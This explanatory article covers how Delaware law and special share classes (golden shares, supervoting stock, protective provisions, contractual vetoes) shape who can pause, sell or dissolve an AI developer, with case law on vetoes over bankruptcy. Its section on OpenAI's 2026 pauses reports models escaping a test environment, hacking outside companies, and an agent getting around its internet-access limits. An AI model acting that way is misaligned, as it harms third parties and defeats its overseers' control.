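# Veto rights and special share classes in the governance of AI developers

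## What shareholders decide, and what it takes to stop an AI developer

A share in a company usually gives its holder a claim on the company's value and a vote on a few large decisions. A company can separate the two by issuing a share that is worth almost nothing but lets its holder choose directors or veto a sale of the business. Governments hold shares of this kind in some industries, and several developers of advanced AI have built their governance on them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

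These rights matter most when someone wants an AI developer to stop. "Shutdown" can mean anything from pausing one training run (the long computation that produces or improves a model) to dissolution, the legal end of the company, followed by payment of its debts and distribution of what remains. Different people make these decisions, and a special share gives its holder power over only some of them. Which ones depends first on how the law ordinarily divides powers within a company. For most of the companies concerned, that is the law of Delaware, the US state where many large American companies are incorporated.

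### Managers, directors and shareholders

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business and affairs or directs the people who do. In practice, directors leave the daily work to officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), whom the board usually picks. Shareholders elect the directors and by default can remove them, with or without cause, by a majority of the shares entitled to vote in director elections. They also vote on a short list of other decisions that the statute reserves for them, which doesn't include whether to train a model. A shareholder with 60 per cent of the votes who dislikes a training run therefore has no right to stop it, and can only replace the directors and hope the new ones stop it.

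A company can change much of this default arrangement in its charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation. This founding document creates the company's share classes and their rights, and section 102 of the Delaware Code requires it to set them out. A share class is a group of shares with the same rights, and a special share class has voting, appointment or consent rights that differ from those of ordinary shares. The charter can also give some of the board's powers to another person, who then takes on the duties that come with them.

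Those duties are chiefly fiduciary. Directors, and sometimes a controlling shareholder, have a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on the company's behalf. A board that halts a project on the advice of its safety staff is fairly well protected, because Section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom they chose with reasonable care.

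Directors have even more discretion in a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of affected people and a stated public benefit. Sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* (2026) set out the rules. OpenAI Group, the business that builds OpenAI's models, is a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit foundation that controls it, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Anthropic is also a PBC. The balancing duty allows directors to stop development even when that is costly, but doesn't require them to, since they can weigh the same facts and decide to continue.

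### The ladder of shutdown decisions

The table below orders shutdown decisions by their legal weight, with the approval that Delaware law requires when the charter adds nothing.

| Decision | Who takes it | Shareholder vote |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Managers, under the board's direction | None |
| Withdraw or withhold a model | Managers, under the board's direction | None |
| Close a unit | Managers or the board | None |
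| Sell all or substantially all assets | The board | Majority of the outstanding voting stock |
| File for bankruptcy | The board | None |
| Dissolve the company | A majority of the whole board | Majority of the outstanding voting stock |

The statute has no special procedure for pausing a training run, pulling a model from customers or closing a research unit. These decisions count as management of the business, so they belong to the board and, in practice, to the managers under it. Even when the board itself votes, three directors on a board of nine can carry a decision, because five make a quorum and only a majority of those five is needed, unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook) require more.

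Under the Delaware Code's *§ 271. Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, a board that wants to sell the whole business needs the approval of holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, at a meeting called on at least 20 days' notice. Shares whose holders don't attend still count towards the total, so if holders of 70 shares in every hundred attend and split 45 to 25 in favour, the sale fails. Selling the models, the code and the computing contracts together would probably require a vote, though the statute gives no percentage; selling one data centre normally would not. A developer cannot avoid the rule by keeping its models in a wholly owned subsidiary, because the subsidiary's assets count as the parent's. It can, however, pledge all its assets to a lender without asking shareholders, and section 271 requires no vote if the lender later seizes and sells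 them.

Dissolution needs the most agreement. A majority of the whole board (five of nine directors, however few attend) must adopt a resolution, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. A board committee could pause a training run if the board gave it that power, but it cannot start a dissolution, because section 141 bars committees of companies formed since July 1996 from approving or recommending anything the statute requires to be submitted to shareholders for approval. Shareholders can dissolve the company without its directors only if every holder with a vote consents in writing, so the owner of a single voting share can block them.

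Federal law governs a bankruptcy case, but Delaware's rules on sales and dissolutions do not require a shareholder vote to file one. The decision therefore falls under the board's general power to manage the company. A company whose shareholders refuse to dissolve it may still end up in bankruptcy court on the directors' decision alone.

The legal weight of a decision is a poor guide to how much AI work it stops. A pause can stop the computation the same day, while a sale of the whole business may stop nothing, since the buyer can carry on with the same models. Under the Delaware Code, a dissolved company continues to exist for three years, or longer if the state's Court of Chancery so directs, to settle its debts and dispose of its property. It may not continue its old business during that time, but whoever buys its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is not bound by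 that restriction.

When shareholders do vote, they vote on a proposal from the board. Directors may abandon a sale even after shareholders approve it, subject to any contract with the buyer, and may abandon a dissolution if their resolution reserved the right to do so. The ordinary shareholder vote is therefore a kind of collective veto, because shareholders can reject what the board proposes but cannot sell or dissolve the company themselves unless they all agree.

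### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct between July and October 2026 shows that the lower decisions need little formality. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and of four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in a post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it had halted inference (the running of trained models) in its research clusters for frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It had also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, while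 smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety work (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, but the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published the post on 1 September.

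During the same weeks, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its next frontier model, because of the model's hacking abilities. The company made this decision itself and told the government as a courtesy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

OpenAI's September pause went further. On 20 September an agent, a model that acts through software tools, got around the limits on its internet access during a training exercise, and staff shut the exercise down manually. OpenAI then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to its statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. News of the pause came hours after the company disclosed, on Friday 25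 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and made this public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports a pause of 11 days, which fits a count from the incident. If the wider halt began only on 25 September, it lasted about six days.

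OpenAI announced each of these stops as its own decision. Neither of its two posts mentions a shareholder vote or a board resolution, and neither credits the foundation's safety committee, which can order a halt to releases. The episode is good evidence that a developer can stop frontier training without consulting its shareholders, but it doesn't show whether the directors decided or only the managers. The August rules place some of this power well below the board. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By comparison, calling a shareholder meeting on a sale takes at least 20 days.

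Resuming training was as informal as pausing it. Delaware law gave shareholders no vote on the decision to resume in August or October, so an investor had no default right to prolong the pause.

### Four kinds of right

Special share classes change these defaults, and their effect depends on which rights the shares carry. A veto right lets its holders stop a decision by refusing consent, but does not let them order any action. It usually rests on a protective provision, a charter clause listing the acts that need the consent of a given class. A golden share is a single share, or a very small holding, that carries a veto.

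An appointment right is a right to elect or remove some or all directors. Section 141 of the Delaware Code allows a charter to give a class of shares its own directors, and to give those directors more votes than the others. On a board of five, one class-elected director with five votes would outvote the other four. Only the class that elected such a director can remove that director without cause. OpenAI's foundation has the sole power to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, according to a statement by Delaware's attorney general quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The holder of an appointment right can bring about steps such as a pause only indirectly, by installing directors who can order them. Those directors owe their fiduciary duty to the company, and may look at the evidence and decline to do what the holder hoped.

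A supervoting share has more votes than is proportionate to its economic stake. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns ten that have ten votes each, while the other 90 have one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 per cent, with a tenth of the equity. If all the shares vote together, that is enough to elect the whole board, and to approve or defeat a sale or dissolution that the board proposes. Supervoting shares therefore work as both a veto and a right to appoint directors, but only while the founder keeps enough of them.

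Rights to convert or redeem a share class determine how long its other rights last. Conversion turns shares of one class into another, often special shares into ordinary ones. Redemption lets the company buy shares back, or lets the holder require it to, on terms fixed in advance. Either can end a veto without anyone overriding it, which a holder who reads only the list of protected acts may miss. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust that appoints directors there, which has a similar effect.

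### The asymmetry of vetoes

A veto preserves what a company is already doing, which at an AI developer is usually training models. That training continues by default unless someone decides to stop it. Nobody has to approve it again, so a veto holder has no request to refuse.

Suppose a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, holds a golden share in an AI developer. The share lets the trustees veto a sale, a charter change or a dissolution. If the trustees come to believe that the next model is too dangerous to train and the board disagrees, the trustees can't use the veto to stop the training, because training requires none of those three actions. If the board instead wants to dissolve the company and the trustees want it to survive, the trustees can block the dissolution by refusing consent.

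The trustees' veto can delay final forms of shutdown, such as dissolution, but the board can still pause every training run and withdraw every model on its own authority, within its fiduciary duty. The company would then still exist but sit idle.

Careful drafting can change this. If a protective provision required the holder's consent to start any training run above a given size, or to resume training after a safety pause, the holder could keep a stop in place by withholding consent. The veto would still preserve the existing state of affairs, which would now be a pause. The provision would not cover a run that began before it took effect. A charter could also use section 141 to give the holder the power to order a halt, which goes further than a veto.

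A holder without either clause can still bargain if the charter requires the holder's consent to issue new shares. AI developers need large amounts of new money, so the holder can offer that consent in exchange for a pause. But a developer with enough cash can finish the run before it has to raise more money.

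## How a small holding becomes a veto

Delaware law gives every class of shares a veto over charter amendments that would damage that class's rights. A company can create other vetoes by listing decisions that need a class's consent, raising the number of votes a decision requires, giving one share a fixed fraction of the votes, or signing a contract with a shareholder. None of these methods requires the holder to own much of the company's value.

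### The class vote in the statute

To amend its charter, a company normally needs a board resolution and then the votes of a majority of the outstanding stock. Section 242 of the Delaware Code also requires a separate vote by a class of stock if the amendment would change the number of shares of that class the company may issue, change their par value (a nominal value with little economic meaning today), or alter their "powers, preferences, or special rights" to the class's disadvantage. The class has this vote even if its shares ordinarily carry no vote.

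Suppose an AI developer has a million ordinary shares and one golden share, whose holder can veto a dissolution. The directors and all the ordinary shareholders want to delete that right, but the amendment also needs a majority of the golden share's class. That class has only one share, so its holder can block the amendment. In a class of 100 shares, a majority is 51, so a holder of 50 can block it.

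A charter can remove part of this protection by letting a majority of all the voting stock change the number of authorised shares in a class. Section 242 has no such opt-out for amendments that harm a class's special rights.

Whether shares are labeled a class or a series also affects when their holders vote separately. If an amendment harms only one series, a subdivision of a class, that series votes alone. But a series gets no separate vote on changes to share numbers or par value, as Troutman Pepper (2023) notes. The US National Venture Capital Association's model charter, *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, warns that "Class B" stock will generally count as a separate class unless the charter very clearly makes it a series.

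### What Fox and Snap shareholders could not block

In 2022 Fox and Snap amended their charters to shield officers from damages for breaching their duty of care. Fox's Class B holders and Snap's Class C holders approved the changes. Neither company sought approval from its Class A holders, whose shares ordinarily have no vote. Two Class A holders sued, arguing that every share carries the powers to vote, to sell and to sue, and that the amendments had taken away part of the power to sue.

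The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the shareholders in January 2024. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, read the words "powers, preferences, or special rights" together with the sections of the code on creating share classes. He concluded that they cover rights that belong to a class and appear in the charter, including those that the statute writes into every charter by default. They do not cover the right to sue a careless officer, which comes with shares of any class. The trial judge had found much to be said for the shareholders' reading but rejected it largely because of two older cases.

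Those cases matter to holders who fear dilution, the shrinking of their percentage as a company issues new shares. In *Dickey Clay* (1942), a company increased its authorised Class A stock, which it had to retire before paying dividends on the common stock. Holders of most of the common shares voted against the increase. The Supreme Court held that they had no class vote, because they kept every right that the charter gave them and lost only their relative position. In *Orban v. Field* (1993), the common shareholders said that a new issue of preferred stock had reduced their voting power to below 10 per cent. The Court of Chancery also found no right to a class vote.

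Creating a new class of shares could therefore reduce a shareholder in an AI developer from a tenth of the votes to a twentieth without any separate vote. By the same reasoning, an amendment that rewrote the public benefit in a PBC's charter would probably not trigger a class vote, since the benefit is not a special right of any one class. The statutory vote protects a veto already in the charter but does not extend it to other decisions.

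### Protective provisions

A holder who wants a say over business decisions needs a protective provision. In the September 2023 edition of the NVCA model, the company may not take any of the listed actions without the consent of the "Requisite Holders", a set proportion of the preferred shareholders. Preferred stock, the class that venture investors usually buy, is paid before common stock if the company is sold or closed. The first item on the list is to "liquidate, dissolve or wind-up the business and affairs of the Corporation", together with mergers and sales of the company. Later items, some of them optional, include charter amendments, new shares, borrowing, dividends and changes to the size of the board. None covers a pause in training. NVCA released revised model documents in October 2025. The dissolution item also appears, in nearly the same words, in a real company's 2023 charter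 on CapEdge, a database of securities filings.

The strength of such a clause depends partly on whose consent it requires. The usual threshold is more than half of the preferred shares. Some lead investors ask for wording that requires their own vote to be part of that majority, as Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* explains. An investor with 20 per cent of the preferred stock could then block a decision that the other 80 per cent supported. If the preferred stock made up a quarter of the company, that investor would hold a veto with a 5 per cent stake.

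The NVCA clause forbids the company to "effect" a listed act without consent. Its drafters chose that word so that a board decision taken beforehand would not breach the clause. Directors can therefore debate, plan and vote for a dissolution before they ask the investors, but the company needs the investors' consent to carry it out. Because the clause requires written consent or an affirmative vote, not replying has the same effect as refusing.

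An optional phrase makes any act taken without the required consent "null and void ab initio", meaning void from the start. The drafters added it in response to *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), in which a company had issued promissory notes without a preferred shareholder's required consent. The Court of Chancery declined to cancel the notes. It reasoned that money could compensate the investor, while cancellation might make the company insolvent. Delaware courts refused to weigh the harms this way in later cases where the parties had agreed that a forbidden act would be void.

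The grounds for a refusal depend on who holds the veto. Some charters require the approval of one or more investor-appointed directors instead of the shareholders' consent. The NVCA drafters note that shareholders may generally give or withhold consent in their own economic interest, whereas these directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and all its shareholders. An investor who stands to lose money in a dissolution could refuse consent for that reason alone, but a director would need a reason that served the company.

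Courts do not fill gaps in these lists. Special rights of preferred stock "must be expressed clearly and will not be presumed or implied", according to Business Law Today. The NVCA model therefore treats an exclusive licence of substantially all the company's assets like a sale. Without that wording, a developer might license its models exclusively to another company and argue that this was not a sale.

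### Supermajority thresholds

A charter can also create vetoes by raising the number of votes a decision needs. If approval takes a fraction *q* of all votes, anyone who holds more than 1 − *q* can defeat a proposal by withholding their votes. Suppose a company has 1,000 votes and a threshold of 85 per cent. A holder with 151 votes leaves only 849, one short of the 850 required. A holder with 150 cannot block alone, because the remaining 850 are enough.

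When the threshold counts all voting power, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. With an 85 per cent threshold, if holders of 10 per cent of the votes abstain, opponents need only slightly more than 5 per cent to block a proposal. If holders of 16 per cent abstain, the proposal fails even if nobody votes against it.

| Approval needed, as a share of all votes | Holding that blocks alone | Opposition that blocks if a tenth of the votes are absent |
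|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 50% | 40% |
| At least two-thirds | More than 33.3% | More than 23.3% |
| At least 75% | More than 25% | More than 15% |
| At least 85% | More than 15% | More than 5% |

A voting threshold within a class can turn an even smaller stake into a veto. Suppose a class has 100 of a company's 1,000 votes and the charter requires two-thirds of the class to approve a sale. Approval takes 67 votes, so a holder of 34 votes, or 3.4 per cent of the company's total, can block the sale.

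Under section 242, a charter clause that requires a greater vote than the statute does can be changed only by that same greater vote, so a simple majority cannot delete an 85 per cent rule and then pass what the rule would have stopped. The section also applies to board votes. If a charter requires seven of nine directors to approve a dissolution, three directors can block it, and removing the requirement also takes seven.

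A high voting threshold lets any large enough group of holders block a decision, whereas a golden share gives that power to a specific holder. Investors who forget to vote count toward the blocking group. A high threshold can also protect someone else's special right. At Anthropic, terminating the trust requires a supermajority, so a minority of investors can keep it in place.

Absent votes do not always help opponents. For companies listed on a stock exchange, section 242 allows a change in the number of authorised shares if more votes are cast for it than against it. With 300 votes for, 200 against and 500 absent, such an amendment passes, although it would fail if it needed a majority of all 1,000. In *Salama v. Simon*, a Delaware case, a shareholder argued that a charter's own reference to a majority of all outstanding voting power ruled out the easier test. The legislature has since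 provided that, from 1 August 2026, such a standard clause leaves the easier test in place unless it expressly rejects that test or requires a still higher vote. A listed developer can therefore obtain approval for new shares that dilute an ordinary blocking minority more easily than for most other amendments.

### A share that new stock cannot dilute

A holder with a fixed number of votes loses influence whenever the company issues more voting stock. A charter can prevent this by fixing the holder's percentage of the vote. According to Libnanews, Anthropic's founders jointly control a share that carries a fixed 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole.

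To give one share a fraction *f* of the total votes, the charter must give it *f*/(1 − *f*) times the votes of all the other shares. For 50.1 per cent, the multiplier is 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004. If the other shareholders have 1,000 votes, the special share has about 1,004. If the company then issues 500 new shares with one vote each, the others have 1,500 votes and the special share has about 1,506, which is still 50.1 per cent of the total. A fixed block of 1,004 votes would have fallen to about 40 per cent.

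The size of the new issue doesn't change the special share's fraction of the vote. If the other shares have *N* votes, the special share has *N* × *f*/(1 − *f*), for a total of *N*/(1 − *f*). The special share therefore has a fraction *f* of the total, whatever the value of *N*. Its economic value doesn't enter the calculation, so its holder could own almost none of the company's equity.

Unlike the shareholders in *Dickey Clay* and *Orban*, the holder has a formula that protects its relative position as well as the rights attached to each share. The statutory class vote in turn protects the formula. An amendment cutting the share from 50.1 to 40 per cent would adversely change a special right in the charter, so the holder could reject it in the class vote as well as the general vote.

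With 50.1 per cent of the votes, the holder can block any proposal that needs a majority of all the votes, and can approve one alone once the board has proposed it. If the threshold is 85 per cent, the holder can still block a proposal alone but needs another 34.9 percentage points from other shareholders to approve it. The fixed percentage does not help the holder in a separate vote of another class.

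### Vetoes by contract

A company can also promise a veto in a stockholder agreement, a contract with one or more of its shareholders. The leading Delaware case concerns the investment bank Moelis & Company. When the bank went public in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, had 96.8 per cent of the voting power through two classes of shares, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He also had an agreement with the company whose main terms required the board to get his approval in advance for a range of corporate actions and to recommend his nominees for a majority of the seats, according to Milbank's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Validity of New Wave Stockholder Agreement Terms*.

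A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that various provisions of the agreement were invalid under section 141, which gives the board the power to manage the company. A charter can limit that power, but this agreement was only a contract. Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) describes such provisions as common, so the ruling threatened many other companies' agreements. NVCA responded by advising companies to consider moving such covenants into the charter if they wanted shareholders to control decisions that would otherwise be the board's, according to Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024).

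Within months, in June 2024, Delaware's legislature passed what became section 122(18) of the code, which lets a company cede some governance rights to shareholders by contract in exchange for something of value. Olshan's *Law360 Reports on Delaware Supreme Court Case to Protect DGCL* notes that the new law did not make the Moelis appeal moot, and the case continued under the old law.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the fund had sued too late. The result depended on whether the agreement was void or only voidable. A company cannot ratify a void act, and a court will hear a challenge to it at any time, but a voidable act stands unless someone challenges it in time. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, explain that the court asked whether the company had any lawful way to reach the same result,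 not whether it had chosen a valid method. The company could have done so by amending its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable. The fund's claim had arisen in 2014, and the court applied a three-year limit by analogy, according to HSF Kramer (2026). The court also rejected the argument that the agreement was a continuing wrong, which would have kept the claim alive.

The ruling is weak authority for the validity of contractual vetoes. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether the founder's rights were lawful and avoided the substance of the section 122 amendment. A company that signs such an agreement today has firmer support in section 122(18). In practice, the ruling makes it harder to challenge the basic validity of older agreements, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses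 Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026). If an AI developer signed an agreement while it was small and faced its first dispute over a dangerous model five years later, a shareholder would probably be too late to challenge the agreement as a whole, even though nobody had yet used the veto.

A veto is still stronger in a charter than in a contract. If a company breaks a consent right in its charter, the holder can argue that the act itself was void or voidable, but a right that appears only in a contract may give the holder no more than a claim for breach. A charter amendment must also follow the procedure in section 242, whereas the parties to a contract can usually change it between themselves. The charter is on file with the state, while a private company can often keep its shareholder agreements confidential, so employees or outside investors may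 not know about a veto held by contract.

### Several vetoes at once

An AI developer can have several veto holders, such as a trust, the founders, a lead investor and a government. Each additional required consent lowers the chance that a decision passes. If four holders must all agree, and each does so independently with probability 0.8, the chance of approval is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With ten holders, it falls to about 11 per cent.

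Real holders are seldom independent. They read the same safety reports, hire advisers from the same few law firms and may own stakes that gain or lose value together. Suppose every holder accepts the easy half of proposals, and each independently accepts a hard one with probability 0.6. Each holder still consents 80 per cent of the time, but all four now accept about 56 per cent of proposals, made up of the easy half and 13 per cent of the hard half. If the four always made the same decision, the figure would be 80 per cent, and the three extra vetoes would block nothing more.

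Fewer proposals pass when the holders have opposed interests. A lender and the founders, for example, may each refuse deals that the other favours. If no two of the four holders ever rejected the same proposal, their refusals would add up to 80 per cent of proposals and only 20 per cent would pass. An individual approval probability of 0.8 is therefore compatible with an overall pass rate anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, and the 41 per cent figure holds only if the holders' decisions are independent.

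Holders also respond to each other. A holder who expects another to refuse can consent without changing the outcome and avoid the blame. If three of four holders have agreed, the fourth knows that the decision depends on one signature and can ask for something in return, such as money or a board seat. The company can change the proposal until the most reluctant holder accepts it, which raises the chance of approval but gives that holder the most influence over the terms.

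The same arithmetic applies to a charter that requires consent to resume training after a safety pause. If four holders had such vetoes and decided independently, the developer would have a 41 per cent chance of resuming at its first request. The pause would continue until all four agreed.

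## Whether a veto holder can block dissolution or bankruptcy

If the charter requires a share class's consent to dissolve the company, that class can block dissolution by refusing before the company files its dissolution papers with the state. A right to block a bankruptcy filing is less reliable. Courts have enforced it for an investor with a substantial investment in the company, but they have repeatedly declined to enforce it for lenders with a token share.

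### From the resolution to the last payment

After the board resolves to dissolve the company, the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires the board to notify every shareholder who can vote on the resolution that it has been adopted and that a meeting will be held. If the shareholders approve, the company files a certificate of dissolution with Delaware's Secretary of State. The certificate states that both the board and the shareholders approved the dissolution and gives the date of approval. The company is dissolved when the certificate takes effect.

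| Step | Who can refuse | What can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Enough directors to prevent a majority of the whole board, or fewer if the charter or bylaws require a larger vote | A rule requiring more than one meeting |
| Shareholder vote | Holders of half the votes, or a class with a veto | The notice period, or a lawsuit over the vote |
| Filing | The board, if its resolution reserved the right to abandon the plan | Unpaid state franchise tax |
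| Winding-up | Nobody | A request for a receiver |
| Claims | A claimant, who can reject the company's offer of security | Lawsuits over rejected claims |
| Payment to shareholders | Nobody | Unpaid creditors, and a wait of at least 150 days after the last rejection notice |

After the filing, a veto over dissolution has no effect. A shareholder who opposed the closure can still ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of the company's property and settles its affairs. Creditors and directors can also ask, at any time. A receiver could take control of an AI developer's models from its directors, but would not restart the business.

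Under the statute's main claims procedure, the company must give creditors at least 60 days to submit their claims. It then has 90 days to reject a claim, and the creditor has 120 days to sue over the rejection. Shareholders can receive nothing until 150 days after the last rejection, so if a claim arrives on day 60 and the company takes the full 90 days to reject it, they must wait until at least day 300.

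An AI developer might face lawsuits over harm that its released models cause years after it closes. A company using the main procedure must ask the court to decide how much to set aside for unknown claims that are likely to emerge within five years, and the court can extend that period to ten. A company using the simpler alternative must set aside money for claims likely to emerge within ten years. Shareholders who receive a distribution may have to pay creditors, but never more than they received.

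A charter can also give a company an end date. The company dissolves on that date without a board resolution or a shareholder vote, even if nobody files a certificate of dissolution. If an AI developer's charter set an end date in 2035, those who wanted the company to continue would have to amend the charter before then. Holders of a class with a veto over that amendment could refuse consent and let the company dissolve, whereas a veto usually prevents dissolution.

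### Sears Hometown

Closing part of a company usually requires no shareholder vote, so even a majority holder cannot block it by voting against it. Edward Lampert faced this problem in 2019 as the majority holder of Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, an American retailer he controlled through his investment firm. A committee of the company's board planned to liquidate Hometown, the weaker of its two businesses, and Lampert thought the plan would destroy value.

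Lampert used his votes to remove two directors and change the bylaws. Under the new rule, the board could liquidate Hometown only if 90 per cent of the directors approved the plan at two meetings held at least 30 business days apart. The Delaware Code lets bylaws raise the board vote required for a decision.

On any board with fewer than ten members, a 90 per cent threshold requires every director's vote, since even eight out of nine is only 89 per cent. The bylaw therefore let a single director block the liquidation, and it imposed a delay of about six weeks even if all the directors agreed. Lampert had used an ordinary voting majority to gain something close to a veto, which the charter did not give him.

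In *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2024), a suit by minority shareholders, the Delaware Court of Chancery distinguished between refusing to support a change and using votes to impose one. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies Controlling Stockholders' Fiduciary Duties* (2024), a controlling holder owes no fiduciary duty to the company or the minority when voting against a transaction, abstaining or refusing to sell shares. A controlling holder who votes to change the status quo must show good faith and a legitimate objective, have reasonable grounds for believing that action is necessary, and choose reasonable means.

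Lampert met that test because the court accepted that he honestly believed the liquidation would harm the company and had reasonable grounds for that belief. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* explains that the court applied enhanced scrutiny, under which judges examine both the reasons for an action and the means. That standard is more demanding than the usual deference to business decisions but less demanding than the test the court applied to what Lampert did next.

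Lampert bought out the minority shareholders, and the court held that this breached his duties. A controlling holder who does this generally has to prove "entire fairness", meaning that both the price and the process were fair. Lampert failed on both, although Dechert notes that the damage was far smaller than the shareholders had claimed. The difference in outcome makes sense because a bad liquidation would have reduced the value of every share, including Lampert's, whereas in the buyout he saved money by paying the minority shareholders less.

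The ruling gives a founder who controls an AI developer considerable freedom to keep it open. The founder can defeat a dissolution by voting no, without justifying the decision. Copying Lampert's bylaw to prevent a pause in training would be riskier. A six-week wait may be a reasonable precaution before closing a chain of shops, but a training run that the safety staff consider dangerous could finish in that time. A court might well find the bylaw unreasonable even if the founder acted in good faith. Dechert points out that the court left open what standard applies if a controlling holder changes the rules on a "clear day", before any dispute arises. A founder who adopted the bylaw early might therefore face less scrutiny.

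### Lenders with golden shares

A veto over dissolution does not necessarily cover bankruptcy, which the board can ordinarily begin without a shareholder vote. Lenders have long wanted a say in that decision because a bankruptcy filing usually stops them from seizing collateral. Skadden (2017) describes how they have used a golden share to get one. The borrower, often a limited liability company (LLC), issues the lender an ownership interest with no economic value and amends its operating agreement, the LLC's equivalent of a charter and bylaws, to require every owner's consent for a voluntary bankruptcy.

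State law determines who can file for bankruptcy on a company's behalf, and a bankruptcy court must dismiss a petition that lacks the required approval. But several federal appeals courts have said that a borrower cannot waive bankruptcy protection in advance. One court reasoned that otherwise "astute creditors would routinely require their debtors to waive" (quoted in Carlson 2023, *Can “Golden Shares” and “Blocking Directors” Actually Prevent Filings?*). The two principles conflict over a lender's golden share, which looks like a matter of company structure but can have the same effect as a waiver.

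*In re Intervention Energy Holdings, LLC* concerned a lender, EIG, that was owed more than $140 million. In December 2015 EIG agreed to hold off on collecting the debt, on condition that the borrower give it one common unit and require every unit holder's consent before filing for bankruptcy. The other owner had 22 million units, according to JD Supra's *Intervention Energy*. EIG therefore obtained its veto with a single unit, for which it paid one dollar. The company filed without EIG's consent in 2016, and the Delaware bankruptcy court let the case continue because it considered the veto a waiver of the right to bankruptcy, and therefore void.

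In *Lake Michigan Beach Pottawattamie Resort*, decided the same year in Illinois, a lender agreed to delay collecting its debt in return for becoming a "special member" that could block bankruptcy. It had no right to distributions, no duty to contribute capital and no fiduciary duty. This court also refused to dismiss the bankruptcy filing. It was more open to a blocking director, a board member whom a lender chooses and whose consent the company needs to file for bankruptcy, but only if that director has the normal duties to the company. Those duties would sometimes require the director to approve a bankruptcy that the lender opposed.

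### Investors with a veto over bankruptcy

Franchise Services of North America, once one of the continent's largest car rental companies, gave an investor a veto over bankruptcy. The investment bank Macquarie put $15 million into the company through a subsidiary called Boketo, which in return received all of the preferred stock, convertible into 49.76 per cent of the equity. The charter required a majority of each class of stock to approve a "Liquidation Event", which expressly included preparing or filing a bankruptcy petition.

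The company also owed Macquarie $3 million in fees, which it refused to pay. In June 2017 it filed for bankruptcy without asking the shareholders for approval, because it feared they would refuse. Macquarie and Boketo asked the court to dismiss the case. The company replied that Macquarie was really a creditor with a golden share.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal in 2018. Judge King (2018), in *Franchise Svc of North America v. United States Trustee, et al*, did not believe that Macquarie had invested $15 million just to protect a $3 million bill. The court held that federal law does not take away a genuine shareholder's vote merely because the company also owes that shareholder money. It declined to decide whether golden shares in general are valid. It assumed, without deciding, that Delaware law permits such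 a charter clause, according to Cullens Group's *Legal Note* (2019).

The Delaware bankruptcy court took a different view in *Pace Industries* (2020). An investor held most of a manufacturer's preferred stock, and the charter required that class's consent to a bankruptcy filing. The company filed without it. Judge Mary Walrath refused to dismiss the case, even though the investor was not a creditor. She held that a minority shareholder's veto could also violate federal policy, and that the veto alone would give the investor a fiduciary duty under Delaware law.

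| Case | Holder | Right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intervention Energy* (2016) | Lender with one unit | Consent of every unit holder to bankruptcy | Bankruptcy continued |
| *Lake Michigan Beach* (2016) | Lender as "special member" | Consent to bankruptcy, with no fiduciary duty | Bankruptcy continued |
| *Franchise Services* (2018) | $15 million investor, with $3 million of unpaid fees | Class vote on bankruptcy | Bankruptcy dismissed |
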